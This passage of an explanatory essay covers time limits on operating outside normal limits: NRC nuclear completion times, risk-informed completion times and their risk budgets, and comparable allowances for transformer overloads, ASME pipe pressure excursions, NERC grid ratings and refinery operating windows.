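The completion time makes up most of the total time a fault lasts when a daily check reveals it, but very little when the fault stays hidden until the next calibration. For the signal test, cutting the completion time from 72 hours to 24 would reduce the average total from 95 days to 93, while testing twice as often would reduce it to 49.

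A test counts as on time if the crew does it within 1.25 times the interval. The NRC allows this for "operational flexibility", because a test may fall due while the plant is in an unsuitable state or the crew is busy. A 184-day interval can therefore become 230 days, which adds 23 days to the average time a fault goes undetected. That increase alone is over seven times the completion time. Since each interval starts at the previous test, an owner who always used the extension would do eight tests in the time meant for ten.

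Sometimes a crew misses a test. Normally the operator would then have to declare the LCO not met and might have to shut down, although the equipment probably works. The NRC therefore lets the operator delay that declaration for up to 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, counting from when the missed test is discovered. The operator must reasonably expect the equipment to pass, and a delay of more than 24 hours also requires a risk evaluation. If the equipment fails the late test, the operator must declare the LCO not met immediately, and the completion time starts.

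For a 12-hour check the delay is at most a day, but for an 18-month calibration it can be another 18 months. If the owner notices the omission just after the extended interval of 22.5 months ends, 40.5 months could pass between calibrations. A fault would then go undetected for about 20 months on average, instead of nine. Allowing such a long delay relies heavily on the expectation that the equipment works, which the test was supposed to check.

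The T/2 formula assumes that the test finds every fault and causes none. If a technician leaves a valve closed after a test, the mistake can go unseen for the whole interval. Testing can also take equipment out of service, so more frequent tests don't always help. If faults arise at a rate λ and each test takes the equipment out for a time τ, the fraction of time it is unavailable, leaving out repairs, is roughly

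λT/2 + τ/T

This is smallest when T = √(2τ/λ). With one fault in ten years and a four-hour test, the best interval is about 35 days.

Staggering the tests of redundant equipment can also reveal common-cause failures sooner. The NRC's model interval for testing the logic that trips the reactor is 92 days on a staggered basis: the crew tests one of the two trains every 92 days, and so each train every 184 days. If a shared cause disables both trains, the next test of either one can reveal the failure, after 46 days on average. If the crew tested both trains on the same day every 184 days, the average would be 92 days.

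## How risk sets the length of a completion time

The first completion times were based largely on judgement. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving plants' applications, traces the fixed times in current licences to operating experience, insights from risk studies and engineering judgement. These times are round numbers such as 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days. An operator may get 72 hours to repair a diesel generator and 72 hours to correct the boron concentration in an accumulator, although the two faults do not add the same risk.

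Owners later began to calculate the risk. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Regulatory Guide 1.177, 2011) dates the first changes that relied partly on PRA to the mid-1980s. These changes typically gave owners longer completion times or longer intervals between tests.

### The risk of one outage

The calculation starts from the core damage frequency, the estimated number of reactor core damage accidents per year of operation. An analyst runs the plant's PRA twice, once for the normal plant and once with the equipment out of service. The difference, multiplied by the length of the outage, is the incremental conditional core damage probability (ICCDP), the extra probability of core damage accumulated during one completion time:

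ICCDP = (core damage frequency with the equipment out − baseline frequency) × duration

Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline is 2×10⁻⁵ a year, or one accident in 50,000 years, and that it rises to 1×10⁻⁴ a year when one train is out. For a completion time of seven days:

(1×10⁻⁴ − 2×10⁻⁵) × 7/365 ≈ 1.5×10⁻⁶

That is about 1 in 650,000, as much as the plant's normal risk over 28 days. If the train is out for seven days three times a year, the total is about 4.6×10⁻⁶, which raises the plant's yearly risk by almost a quarter. A limit on each outage would not prevent this, so someone also has to track the yearly total.

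The formula has to include the duration because a frequency alone doesn't show whether an outage lasts a day or a month. In its inspection manual, the NRC gives this reason for judging temporary outages by accumulated probability, whereas it judges most other reactor problems by the change in yearly frequency.

The formula also assumes that the crew uses all seven days. Many repairs take less time, so the ICCDP often overstates the risk of a single failure. But with a longer completion time, an owner may choose to do planned overhauls at power instead of waiting for a refuelling shutdown, which increases the number of outages whose risks must be added up.

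Analysts repeat the calculation for large early releases, in which a lot of radioactivity escapes before people nearby can get away. The limits for these are ten times lower than those for core damage. This calculation matters most for equipment that protects the containment, because losing that equipment may barely change the core damage frequency.

Industry guidance for maintenance, which the NRC endorsed, sets the scale for these numbers. In slides attached to the NRC's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk* (2007), the staff summarised it as follows:

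| Extra core damage probability from one outage | What the owner must do |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Use normal work controls |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Take extra precautions and consider factors outside the calculation |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Not enter this state voluntarily |

The NRC describes the ICCDP limits in Regulatory Guide 1.177 as consistent with this guidance. The seven days in the example fall just inside the middle band on that scale.

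### Longer fixed times

An owner can use the formula to argue for a new fixed completion time. The NRC (2006) based its model application for containment spray at Combustion Engineering plants on analyses from the plants' owners. If a spray train had the example's risk figures, the extension of its completion time from 72 hours to seven days would raise the ICCDP from about 0.7×10⁻⁶ to 1.5×10⁻⁶.

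Under Regulatory Guide 1.177, even a change that adds little risk must comply with the regulations, preserve several layers of protection and keep sufficient safety margins to be approved. The owner must also monitor its effects afterwards. The guide covers permanent changes as well as one-time extensions for a particular repair. The current version, the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), distinguishes more clearly between temporary and permanent extensions.

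The review has three tiers. In tier 1 the owner calculates the risk of the longer time, including the ICCDP and the change in yearly core damage frequency, and shows that the PRA is good enough to support the result. In tier 2 the owner looks for dangerous combinations of equipment out of service, such as generator A and a pump in train B, and rules out maintenance that would create them. For example, the application for the Combustion Engineering plants added a separate condition, with its own completion time, for a spray train and a containment cooling train that are out together.

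But nobody can list every combination years in advance, so Tier 3 requires a standing programme in which the owner evaluates the actual state of the plant before each maintenance job. The NRC accepts the assessments that owners already do under the maintenance rule as meeting this requirement, if the programme and the PRA are adequate.

The three tiers still produce one fixed number of days, which the analyst calculated for a plant with one train out and everything else roughly normal. On the day of the failure, the rest of the plant may be in better or worse condition than the analyst assumed.

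### Calculating the time from a risk budget

A risk-informed completion time (RICT) avoids this by reversing the calculation. The owner starts with a fixed amount of acceptable risk and works out how long the plant, in its present state, takes to accumulate it:

time = risk budget ÷ (present core damage frequency − baseline frequency)

The method comes from NEI 06-09, a guideline by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's association. The NRC accepted it in May 2007, and the approved edition is NEI 06-09-A. The Technical Specifications Task Force turned the guideline into model licence text, TSTF-505.

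According to the NRC, the budget is 10⁻⁵ for core damage and 10⁻⁶ for large early releases. In the example, the train's outage adds 8×10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency, so the core damage budget lasts 10⁻⁵ ÷ 8×10⁻⁵ = 0.125 years, or about 46 days. If the same outage raised the frequency of large early releases by 1.5×10⁻⁵ a year, the release budget would last about 24 days, and the owner would have to use the shorter time.

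No RICT may exceed 30 days. This maximum matters most for equipment that hardly affects the calculated risk. Without it, a component whose absence adds only 10⁻⁶ a year could be out of service for ten years before the risk budget ran out, and the requirement to have the component would mean very little.

Extra precautions are required once the accumulated risk reaches a tenth of the budget, which takes about 4.6 days in the example. If the owner expects a planned job to take longer than that, the precautions must start at the earliest appropriate time.

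The table shows results for several illustrative outages, all with a baseline of 2×10⁻⁵ a year and a fixed completion time of seven days. It leaves out large early releases.

| Core damage frequency with the equipment out, per year | Precautions due after | Core damage budget used up after | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 12 days | 122 days | 30 days |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 4.6 days | 46 days | 30 days |
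| 3×10⁻⁴ | 1.3 days | 13 days | 13 days |
| 9×10⁻⁴ | 10 hours | 4.1 days | 7 days |

In the last row, the deadline is later than the calculation would allow, because the fixed completion time stays in the licence and the owner may choose between it and the RICT. The scheme can therefore lengthen a completion time but never shorten it. By the end of the seven days, that plant would have accumulated a risk of 1.7×10⁻⁵, well over the budget. Under the maintenance guidance, the owner is not allowed to plan such an outage, but the seven days still apply after an unexpected failure.

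Whether this happens in practice depends on how cautious the old fixed times were. A member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked about this at the 2007 meeting. According to the NRC, a representative of the South Texas Project, the first plant to apply for the scheme, answered that his plant had found no fixed time that was too long. This is reassuring, but it covers only one plant, and that plant's owner was the applicant.

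The risk at any one moment also has a ceiling. An owner may not voluntarily put the plant in a state with a core damage frequency above 10⁻³ a year, or a large early release frequency above 10⁻⁴ a year. The budget limits only the product of risk and time, so without the ceiling it would allow any state, however dangerous, for a short enough time. For example, an owner could run a plant at a core damage frequency of 10⁻² a year, an average of one accident per century, for almost nine hours.

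Like the 110 °F limit on the suppression pool, the risk ceiling applies from the first minute. But an operator who finds the pool above 110 °F has to shut down, whatever the cause, whereas the risk ceiling only prevents the owner from choosing a dangerous state. Neither number changes what happens at a safety limit. The RICT scheme extends completion times for unmet LCOs but does not change the required performance of the equipment, the required actions or the safety limits.

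### Adding up the extensions

A budget of 10⁻⁵ is generous if an owner uses it often, because each outage gets a new one. In the example, each budget equals half a year of the plant's normal risk.

NEI 06-09-A therefore requires the owner to add up the risk from all operation beyond the fixed completion times. The total must stay below 10⁻⁵ a year for core damage and 10⁻⁶ a year for large early releases. In the example, a 30-day outage runs 23 days beyond the fixed seven, and those days add about 5×10⁻⁶ to the core damage total. Two such outages in one year would slightly exceed that limit. An owner can use the scheme only if the plant's total core damage frequency is also below 10⁻⁴ a year.

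Unlike a deadline, the yearly figure applies after most of the outages have happened, when the owner compares it with the total added risk in a periodic assessment. George Apostolakis, who chaired the 2007 meeting, asked the NRC staff whether the comparison was sound. The yearly figure comes from guidance on permanent changes, such as removing a pump, which raise a plant's risk from then on. The RICT programme adds up temporary increases that have already ended. This seems a reasonable way to notice an owner who relies on extensions too often, but a plant could have a high total in one year and low totals in several others without any lasting change in its risk.

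### When the plant changes

Suppose the train fails on day 0 and the owner calculates a completion time of 46 days, which the maximum cuts to 30. On day 10 another component fails, and the core damage frequency rises from 1×10⁻⁴ to 6×10⁻⁴ a year. The first ten days have used about 2.2×10⁻⁶ of the budget. The remaining 7.8×10⁻⁶ will last another 4.9 days at the new rate, so the deadline moves from day 30 to just before day 15.

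If the crew repairs the second component on day 12, about 4.6×10⁻⁶ of the budget is left. At the original rate that would last three more weeks, until day 33, so the 30-day maximum applies again. The owner doesn't have to recalculate after a change that lowers the risk, but doing so can extend the completion time.

Under fixed completion times, an operator with five faults may meet the deadline for each, but none of those deadlines reflects the combined risk. A RICT takes all five faults into account, and the NRC also requires owners to include equipment that the technical specifications don't cover if it affects the result.

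The owner has to calculate the new completion time before making any planned change. After an unexpected failure, the owner has 12 hours to calculate it, or the fixed completion time of the required action, whichever is shorter. In the example, 12 hours at the higher rate use up about 8×10⁻⁷, or 8 percent of the budget. The delay matters more if the new fault is severe, because an operator may not know for 12 hours that the plant has already run out of time.

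The NRC reported that South Texas prepared for this by calculating about 20,000 combinations of outages. Operators and maintenance planners could look up the result in a database. If a combination was not in the database, they called a risk engineer, who was available day and night.

However, an operator who relies on a RICT beyond the fixed seven days has no fixed time left to fall back on. Suppose the train has been out for 20 days when the other train of the same system fails. The RICT programme no longer applies and the seven days ended almost two weeks ago, so the operator must begin shutting down at once. If the second train had failed on day 3, the operator would also have had to begin shutting down, but a quick repair of that train would have restored the rest of the seven days.

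### Common causes and lost functions

A PRA result for "one train out" doesn't show whether the train broke or the crew took it out for an overhaul. In the earlier diesel generator example, a possible common cause raised the risk of a three-day outage almost sixfold. If it did the same here, the increase would be 4.8×10⁻⁴ a year instead of 8×10⁻⁵, and the budget would last less than eight days instead of 46.

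An engineer can usually settle the matter by inspecting the other train for the same defect. The model licence text deals with the case in which this investigation is still unfinished when the fixed completion time ends. The owner then has two options:

- include the higher chance of a common-cause failure in the calculation;
- leave the calculation as it is and take additional precautions that support the remaining equipment and, where practicable, make the accidents it protects against less likely.

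These options can lead to very different deadlines. In the example, the first would give the operator less than a day beyond the fixed seven, and the second would give 23 more days. To justify the longer deadline, the precautions would have to reduce the risk about fourfold, because the risk accumulated over 30 days at the higher rate would otherwise be almost 4×10⁻⁵. The text does not require the owner to demonstrate that reduction. An owner who still doesn't know after a week why a pump failed has a good reason to choose the first option, but a commercial reason to choose the second.

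The scheme was less strict at first. In 2007 the NRC staff told the advisory committee that the scheme did not require owners to change a RICT because of a possible common cause. The staff considered it enough for owners to check similar equipment, as they already had to, and take extra precautions until the check was complete.

An operator cannot use a RICT after a loss of function, meaning that the system can no longer do its safety task even if nothing else fails. If both trains of a two-train system are out, the operator has to follow the fixed rules, however small the calculated risk.

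Whether a RICT can be used depends on whether the plant can still perform the safety function, not on how many parts are broken. An owner may apply to use one when both grid connections are out, because the diesel generators can still supply the safety equipment. The NRC then expects the owner to show that the generators can carry the load and to identify the plant's other power sources. The RICT could be considerably longer than the old 24-hour limit, which was justified by the same argument.

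It is less clear how to treat equipment that is officially inoperable but partly works. The staff discussed several examples in 2007. If a valve closes too slowly but the crew has already locked it closed, the slowness is harmless, so the owner could count the valve as working in the calculation. A pump that delivers too little pressure in a test could not count as working, because the owner might not know why it was weak or whether it would get worse.

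One example involved a weak earthquake support on a pipe shared by every train of a system. The weak support made all the trains inoperable, even though the system would still work in any accident except an earthquake. The NRC's draft evaluation would have allowed a RICT in this case if the PRA could calculate the earthquake risk. According to the minutes, some staff opposed giving credit for inoperable equipment like this.

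### The suspension in 2016

The NRC announced in March 2012 that owners could apply to use TSTF-505, Revision 1. While reviewing applications from individual plants, NRC staff found problems with the model text. On 15 November 2016 the NRC told the task force about its concerns and suspended its approval of Revision 1. Public meetings followed, the task force sent proposed changes in September 2017, and Revision 2 appeared in July 2018.

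The NRC does not list the concerns in its account of these events, but the conditions attached to Revision 2 suggest that loss of function was one of them. The NRC's template for approving an application is valid only if the owner's programme contains no loss-of-function conditions. Where a licence condition covers "one or more" trains, a note now excludes the case where all required trains are inoperable. Read literally, the note would also rule out a RICT for the weak earthquake support.

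A firm rule seems right when every train is inoperable, because the plant's safety may then depend entirely on the risk model's estimate that no accident will happen in the next few days. If only one train is out and an error in the model makes the deadline too long, the other train can still cope with an accident.

Revision 2 also contains the two options for common-cause failures and limits the owner to calculation methods that the NRC has approved. A RICT is available only while the reactor is in a state that the PRA covers, normally power operation and startup. To use one in hot standby, the owner must show that the PRA gives reliable or conservative results for that state.

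### Comparing repair with shutdown

The operator chooses between repairing the equipment at power and repairing it after a shutdown, and each option has its own risk. But the US budget does not depend on the risk of shutting the plant down, which was outside the scope of the scheme when the NRC staff presented it in 2007.

*Risk-Informed Methodology for decision-making on Technical Specifications Allowed Outage Times* (Authén and Cederhorn, 2024) describes a Swedish method that starts from this choice and sets the completion time at the point where repairing at power becomes as risky as shutting down. The Swedish regulator approved the method, and the owner of one boiling-water reactor used it to revise all of the reactor's completion times.

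The method gives a range. For the upper end, it assumes that the operator knows from the start how long the repair will take and can choose the safer option at once:

longest time = (P + A) ÷ F

Here P is the total risk of shutting down, repairing the equipment and starting up again. F is the extra risk per day of running with the equipment out of service. A is a small extra risk that the method always allows, such as 1 percent of the plant's yearly safety goal.

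For the lower end, it assumes that the operator doesn't know how long the repair will take and always uses the full completion time t. If the crew hasn't finished by then, the plant has to shut down anyway, and so it bears both risks. With an average repair time M and the usual exponential distribution of repair times, the chance that the crew is still working at time t is e^(−t/M). The expected risk is

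F·t + P·e^(−t/M)

The first term grows with each day at power. The second shrinks, because a longer completion time makes a forced shutdown less likely. Their sum is smallest at

shortest time = −M · ln(F·M ÷ P)

The train in the earlier example has F = 8×10⁻⁵ a year, or 2.2×10⁻⁷ a day. If a repair takes three days on average, shutting down for it carries a risk of 2×10⁻⁶, and the accepted extra risk is 10⁻⁷, then the range is 3.3 to 9.6 days. A fixed completion time of seven days would therefore pass. Authén and Cederhorn acknowledge that the range can be broad but find it narrow enough to detect completion times that are badly wrong.

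A RICT of 30 days, however, would let the plant accumulate a risk of 6.6×10⁻⁶, more than three times the assumed risk of shutting down. If shutting down instead carried a risk of 2×10⁻⁵, perhaps because the broken equipment cools the reactor afterwards, an operator who used up the risk budget would have to shut down even though that was the more dangerous option. The Swedish method covers the extreme case in which the plant is at greater risk per day in cold shutdown than at power. It is then always better to repair at power, and the range has no upper limit.

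The Swedish calculation shows which option is safer, while the US budget shows whether the total risk is acceptable. A regulator would ideally want to know both. But the Swedish method requires a good model of the plant during shutdown as well as at power, and in 2007 a US industry committee was still writing the standard for such models.

The Swedish method also doesn't rely on calculation alone. Analysts separately put each fault into one of five classes according to how much of the safety function remains:

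| Effect on plant risk | Typical completion time |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No limit |
| Small | 30 days or more |
| Significant | 7 to 14 days |
| Large | At most 3 days |
| Unacceptable | Shutdown within 0 to 24 hours |

If a main core cooling function can still do its job but could not tolerate another failure, the fault normally belongs in the "large" class. The train in the example would then get at most three days, slightly less than the calculated range. An expert panel recommends a time based on both results and on practical matters such as repair work. Like the NRC, the method does not allow continued operation when a protective function is missing entirely, whatever the calculated risk.

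### How far to trust the risk model

The main objection to all of these calculations is that they depend on the accuracy of the PRA. If analysts left out an accident that the broken train protects against, the calculation understates the train's importance and gives the owner too much time to repair it. This is more serious than an error in the estimate of the plant's total risk, because the owner uses the result to decide, during an actual fault, whether to keep running.

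The NRC argues that most uncertainties have little effect because they tend to affect the baseline and the outage case alike. This is true of some errors. If the model understates the chance that the reactor vessel breaks, which the train could not prevent, both frequencies are too low by the same amount and the difference between them is still correct. But if the grid fails twice as often as the model assumes, and grid failures account for most of the risk, both frequencies double and so does their difference. The train's budget would then last 23 days instead of 46. The argument also fails for an accident that is dangerous only when the train is out, because an error in that accident's frequency affects only the outage case.

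At the 2007 meeting, a risk analyst from South Texas answered that his plant handled large uncertainties with conservative assumptions. A representative of the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, said the plant assumed the worst case for things it could not model accurately. He also expected operators to understand the state of their plant better once they used the scheme.

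Cautious assumptions can make the completion time too long. Suppose analysts don't know which cables a fire would damage and assume that every serious fire disables the train. This raises the plant's total risk, but in the model, taking the train out of service then adds nothing to the fire risk, since the train would have failed in the fire anyway. The difference between the two cases is therefore too small, which lengthens the completion time. A cautious assumption is safe here only if it increases that difference. This helps explain why Authén and Cederhorn want every part of the model to be highly realistic, and to a similar degree.

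The regulator also has the models checked. An owner's PRA must cover fires and floods inside the plant and significant outside hazards such as earthquakes, although the owner may use a cautious estimate where no detailed model exists. Independent experts review the PRA against an engineering standard, and the owner must keep it up to date with the plant as it is built and operated.

In June 2006 the NRC sent four experienced PRA analysts and other staff to review the South Texas plant for three and a half days. They judged the programme adequate overall but found systems that the model did not cover completely. The owner could not use RICTs for those systems until it had improved the model. The owner had also not finished its uncertainty analysis, so the team could review only the plan for it.

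That is a sensible response to a known gap. Unnoticed gaps are harder to handle, and the best protection against them is probably the 30-day maximum. In the example, a 30-day outage would stay within the budget unless the real increase in risk were more than one and a half times the calculated one. If it were three times the calculated one, the plant would accumulate about 2×10⁻⁵, twice the budget. The maximum doesn't help when the calculated time is shorter than 30 days. With a RICT of 13 days, the same threefold error would lead to 3×10⁻⁵, three times the budget.

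The old fixed times also serve as a backup. NRC staff considered abolishing them and relying on calculated times alone, but decided against it for practical reasons. One was that the risk software might turn out to be faulty. Without fixed times, the operator would then have no valid deadline for any broken equipment until the software was repaired.

Inspectors can penalise errors afterwards. The NRC grades mistakes in RICTs by the same procedure as mistakes in other assessments of maintenance risk, measuring how much the owner underestimated the accumulated core damage probability. If an owner calculated an increase in core damage frequency of 8×10⁻⁵ a year and the correct figure was 2×10⁻⁴, the shortfall over 30 days would be about 10⁻⁵, which is as much as the whole budget.

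In 2023 the NRC approved a revision of the scheme, TSTF-591, that changes how owners may update their models. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Correction of TSTF-591, Revision 0* (2024) contains the text and the NRC's evaluation. To adopt the revision, owners must apply to change their licences. The new licence text lists the hazards that a RICT calculation must include and the method for assessing each one, such as a detailed model for fires and a fixed penalty for earthquakes. Owners need the NRC's approval to change anything on this list.

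Under the earlier text, an owner needed the NRC's prior approval for any calculation method the NRC had not already accepted. Under TSTF-591, an owner may use a newly developed method once independent experts have reviewed it and the owner has sent the NRC a report. If the reviewers' objections to the method itself are still open, the owner needs the NRC's approval first. This makes it easier to correct an outdated model, but it also gives the peer reviewers more responsibility for the length of a completion time.

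The NRC's proposed reactor rules of July 2026 would leave the regulation on technical specifications unchanged but expand the use of risk models elsewhere. For example, an owner could use calculated risk to show that a change to the plant is small enough to make without the NRC's approval. Another provision would let owners propose risk-based acceptance criteria in place of prescriptive ones. The same gap in a plant's PRA could then affect permanent changes, which have no 30-day maximum.

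## Excursions that use up equipment life

Some excursions, such as a transformer overload, do permanent damage that the owner has to add up over the equipment's life. High pressure and corrosion can do the same to pipes. The owner can set a limit on the total damage over a year or a lifetime and calculate the allowed time from that.

### Transformer insulation

Paper insulates the windings of a large transformer. Heat breaks down the cellulose in the paper and slowly makes it brittle. Brittle paper may work well enough in normal operation but tear when a short circuit jolts the windings. An overload can therefore cause a failure years later, and a calculation that covers only the risk during the overload would miss it.

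The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) gives a formula for the rate of ageing in its loading guide, standard C57.91:

F = exp(15000/383 − 15000/(θ + 273))

Here θ is the temperature of the hottest point in the winding, in °C. Adding 273 converts it to kelvin, and 383 kelvin is 110 °C. At that temperature F is 1, so an hour of operation uses an hour of normal insulation life. The 110 °C comes from the conditions for which manufacturers rate their transformers. Prolec GE Waukesha's *Thermal Design Considerations* (2024), a manufacturer's presentation, gives these as an average air temperature of 30 °C and a hottest point 80 °C above that.

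At 130 °C the exponent is 39.16 − 37.22 = 1.94, so F is about 7.0. The factors in the table come from *Fuzzy logic applied to the diagnosis of technical conditions of distribution transformers*.

| Hottest winding temperature | Ageing factor F | Insulation life used in four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 110 °C | 1.00 | 4 hours |
| 120 °C | 2.71 | 11 hours |
| 130 °C | 6.98 | 28 hours |
| 140 °C | 17.2 | 69 hours |
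| 150 °C | 40.6 | 162 hours |

The owner calculates an allowed time by deciding how much life to give up and dividing it by F. Suppose the insulation would last 180,000 hours at 110 °C, and the owner accepts a loss of 0.1 percent, or 180 hours, in one emergency. The transformer may then run for about 26 hours at 130 °C or 4.4 hours at 150 °C. Unlike the risk budget of a RICT, the budget of insulation life doesn't reset for the next overload.

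The same division would allow six minutes at 200 °C, where F is 1,723. At such temperatures the insulation can fail in ways the formula leaves out, for example through gas bubbles in the oil. So the owner also needs a temporary upper limit on temperature.

Most of the time a transformer runs cooler than 110 °C and ages slowly. At 90 °C, F is only 0.12, and a whole day uses less than three hours of insulation life. If the winding spends four hours of that day at 130 °C, the day uses 30 hours, about the same as eleven days at 90 °C. Doing this occasionally shortens the insulation's life very little, but if it happened every day, the insulation would last about 16 years.

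### Pipes above their rated pressure

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a design code for pipes in refineries and chemical plants, B31.3. Paragraph 302.2.4 lets a pipe exceed its pressure rating, or the allowable stress in its wall, for a limited number of hours. ASME (2016) gave these values:

| Excess over the rating or allowable stress | Longest single event | Total per year | Owner's approval |
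|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 percent | 10 hours | 100 hours | Required |
| Up to 20 percent | 50 hours | 500 hours | Required |
| Up to 20 percent, if the excess limits itself | 50 hours | 500 hours | Not required |

An excess is self-limiting if, for example, a relief valve opens and stops the pressure from rising further. In the first two cases the designer must also show, by a method the owner accepts, that the pipe will be safe throughout its service life. The 2018 edition added a weld strength reduction factor to the allowance, according to the American National Standards Institute's summary of changes, *ASME B31.3-2022*. The engineering firm Becht's list of the main changes in the 2024 edition, *ASME B31.3 Process Piping*, includes none to this paragraph of the code.

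The full paragraph, which *Allowance for Pressure and Temperature Variations* reproduces, adds conditions that no number of hours can relax:

- The pipe contains no cast iron or other brittle metal in the parts that hold pressure.
- The stress from pressure stays within the yield strength, beyond which the metal deforms permanently.
- The pressure never exceeds the pressure at which the builder tested the pipe.
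- The pipe goes through no more than 1,000 such variations in its life.

A pipe rated for 600 psi could therefore run at up to 798 psi for ten hours, but only if the builder had tested it at 798 psi or more. The yield strength works much like a safety limit here, since the designer is not allowed to plan to exceed it, even briefly.

With only the ten-hour cap, an operator could lower the pressure for a minute after each ten hours and spend nearly the whole year above the rating. The yearly cap prevents this. The code probably caps single events as well because an excess lasting for days is no longer a passing disturbance. The operator has had time to correct the cause, and if the plant needs the higher pressure, the designer should have chosen a stronger pipe. ASME's text supports this reading, because the worst pressure and temperature become the design conditions if the variations don't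 meet every condition of the paragraph. Cumulative damage wouldn't explain the single-event cap, because if damage simply adds up, 100 hours in one stretch do as much harm as ten events of ten hours.

The cap of 1,000 variations limits metal fatigue, because each pressure variation does some damage, however short it is. Over 20 years, the cap allows about one variation a week.

The time limits partly reflect judgement. ASME's code for power plant piping, B31.1, allows a 20 percent excess for up to one hour at a time and 80 hours a year, or a 15 percent excess for up to eight hours at a time and 800 hours a year. Refinery piping is allowed the same 20 percent excess for up to 50 hours at a time. The behaviour of steel alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

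### Adding up creep damage

The hours matter only when the pipe is hot. Little P.Eng.'s *ASME B31.3 Allowances for Pressure and Temperature Variations* (2017), an engineering firm's explanation of the paragraph, notes that the pressure test is enough to show a cool pipe can withstand the excess. Hot metal also creeps, stretching slowly under a steady load until it breaks. A short test can't show how a pipe will hold up to years of creep.

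For hot pipes the code therefore has an appendix with a damage sum, which What Is Piping's *Creep Rupture Usage Factor for Allowable Variations in Elevated Temperature Service* describes. The designer lists every condition in which the pipe will operate. For each one, the designer divides the planned hours t by the hours t_r that the pipe could last if it did nothing else, then adds the fractions:

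u = t₁/t_r1 + t₂/t_r2 + …

The design passes if u is 1 or less. Suppose a pipe will spend 175,000 hours in normal operation, where it could last 350,000, and 2,000 hours in hot excursions, where it could last 5,000. Then u = 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the design passes. If the excursions are hotter and the pipe could last only 3,000 hours in them, u rises to 1.17. The designer must then specify a stronger pipe, make the excursions milder or cut them to 1,500 hours. Over 20 years that is 75 hours a year, so a particular pipe may be allowed less than the code's maximum of 100.

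### Short-term ratings of power lines

A power line also heats up when it carries too much current, and it sags towards the ground as the metal expands. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's reliability standards. Its *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification* (2021) explains that the owner must give each line a normal rating and at least one higher emergency rating with a time limit. A line can carry its normal rating every day without losing life, while an emergency rating assumes what NERC calls "acceptable loss of equipment life".

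NERC works through an example of one line, with loads in megavolt-amperes (MVA):

| Load on the line | Time to reduce it |
|---|---|
| Up to 800 MVA | No limit |
| 800 to 900 MVA | 4 hours |
| 900 to 950 MVA | 15 minutes |
| Above 950 MVA | None; operators must prevent this load in advance |

The grid operator also has to consider the load that the line would carry if another line failed, because the failed line's power moves to the remaining lines almost at once. Suppose the line carries 500 MVA, but a computer simulation shows that a single failure elsewhere would push it to 975. The operator must act now, for example by shifting generation between power plants, even though nothing has failed. If the simulation shows 925 MVA, the operator may rely on the short-term rating and wait, provided there is a plan that would bring the load down within 15 minutes of the failure.

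If demand will fall within the hour anyway, the grid operator may reasonably just watch the load. But NERC warns that waiting for three hours and 45 minutes of the allowed four before acting could use up equipment life, which may be acceptable for the grid but not to the line's owner. NERC's example has no yearly limit like the one for pipes, so an owner who expects frequent overloads has to allow for them when choosing the rating.

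### Thirty minutes to prevent a cascade

Some grid limits, which NERC calls interconnection reliability operating limits, protect the whole network. If too much power flows between two regions, one failure can make the voltage collapse or force more lines out of service, and the blackout spreads. Each limit can be exceeded for a maximum time, T_v, before the risk to the network becomes "greater than acceptable", according to the definition reproduced in ps-wiki's *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*. T_v can be at most 30 minutes.

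Like the 24 hours allowed for a warm suppression pool, the 30 minutes are short enough that the triggering failure is unlikely to happen while the network is vulnerable. If that failure happens once a year on average, the chance that it falls within a given half hour is about 1 in 17,500. If operators went over the limit for half an hour every day, the chance of the failure happening during one of those half hours would be about 1 in 50 over a year.

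NERC's standard *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) forbids operation outside such a limit for a continuous period longer than T_v. The operator must assess the grid at least every 30 minutes and start a corrective plan if it has passed a limit. Unlike a reactor's completion time, the period starts when the grid passes the limit, even if nobody notices at first. An operator who relied on the half-hourly assessment alone could use up the whole period before discovering the problem, so continuous monitoring is essential. But because the standard counts only continuous time, even a brief return within the limit resets the count.

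The 30-minute maximum appeared as early as 2004, in NERC's draft *Operate Within Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits Standard*. The revised standards on operating limits, including TOP-001, took effect on 1 April 2024, according to *2024 SOL Standards* (2023), a presentation by Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas.

People have disagreed about when an operator may use the 30 minutes. NERC (2008), in a filing to the federal energy regulator, described two readings of an earlier standard. One let operators exceed the limit in normal operation as long as they corrected it within 30 minutes, and the other let them exceed it only after something had failed. The second reading is safer because it reserves the time for recovering from trouble, whereas under the first, operators could repeatedly use it to carry more power. NERC's 2021 white paper is similarly strict about stability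 limits. In its framework, when there has been no new failure, a line may carry load up to an emergency rating for that rating's stated time, but the grid must stay within its predetermined stability limits.

### Operating windows in refineries

Refineries have many kinds of damage at once, at very different speeds. The American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice RP 584 deals with them through integrity operating windows, which are limits on variables such as temperature, pressure and acidity. API (2021) defines them as limits that can affect the equipment if operation stays outside them "for a predetermined period of time". Each plant has to work out its own values. RP 584 sorts the limits into three classes, to which Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) gives typical time scales:

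| Class | How fast damage develops outside the limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Hours to days | Operators act immediately |
| Standard | Weeks to months, or the time between planned overhauls | Staff correct it within a set period |
| Informational | Over the long term | Specialists follow the trend |

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives acidic water at the top of a crude oil distillation tower as an example of a critical limit. Suppose the pipe there normally loses 0.2 mm of metal a year and has 4 mm to spare, enough for 20 years. If acid raises the rate to 10 mm a year, the pipe loses about as much metal in a week as it normally does in a year. After a few such weeks, an inspector who had planned to measure the pipe in ten years would have to do it sooner. AIChE describes the windows as a way to keep the conclusions of such inspection plans valid while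 the plant runs.

Staying inside a window makes the damage predictable, though not necessarily slow, according to Inspectioneering. Beyond the window's standard limit, new damage mechanisms can appear, according to Inspenet, an industry site. If they did, the plant's old corrosion rate would be useless for working out how long the excursion may last.

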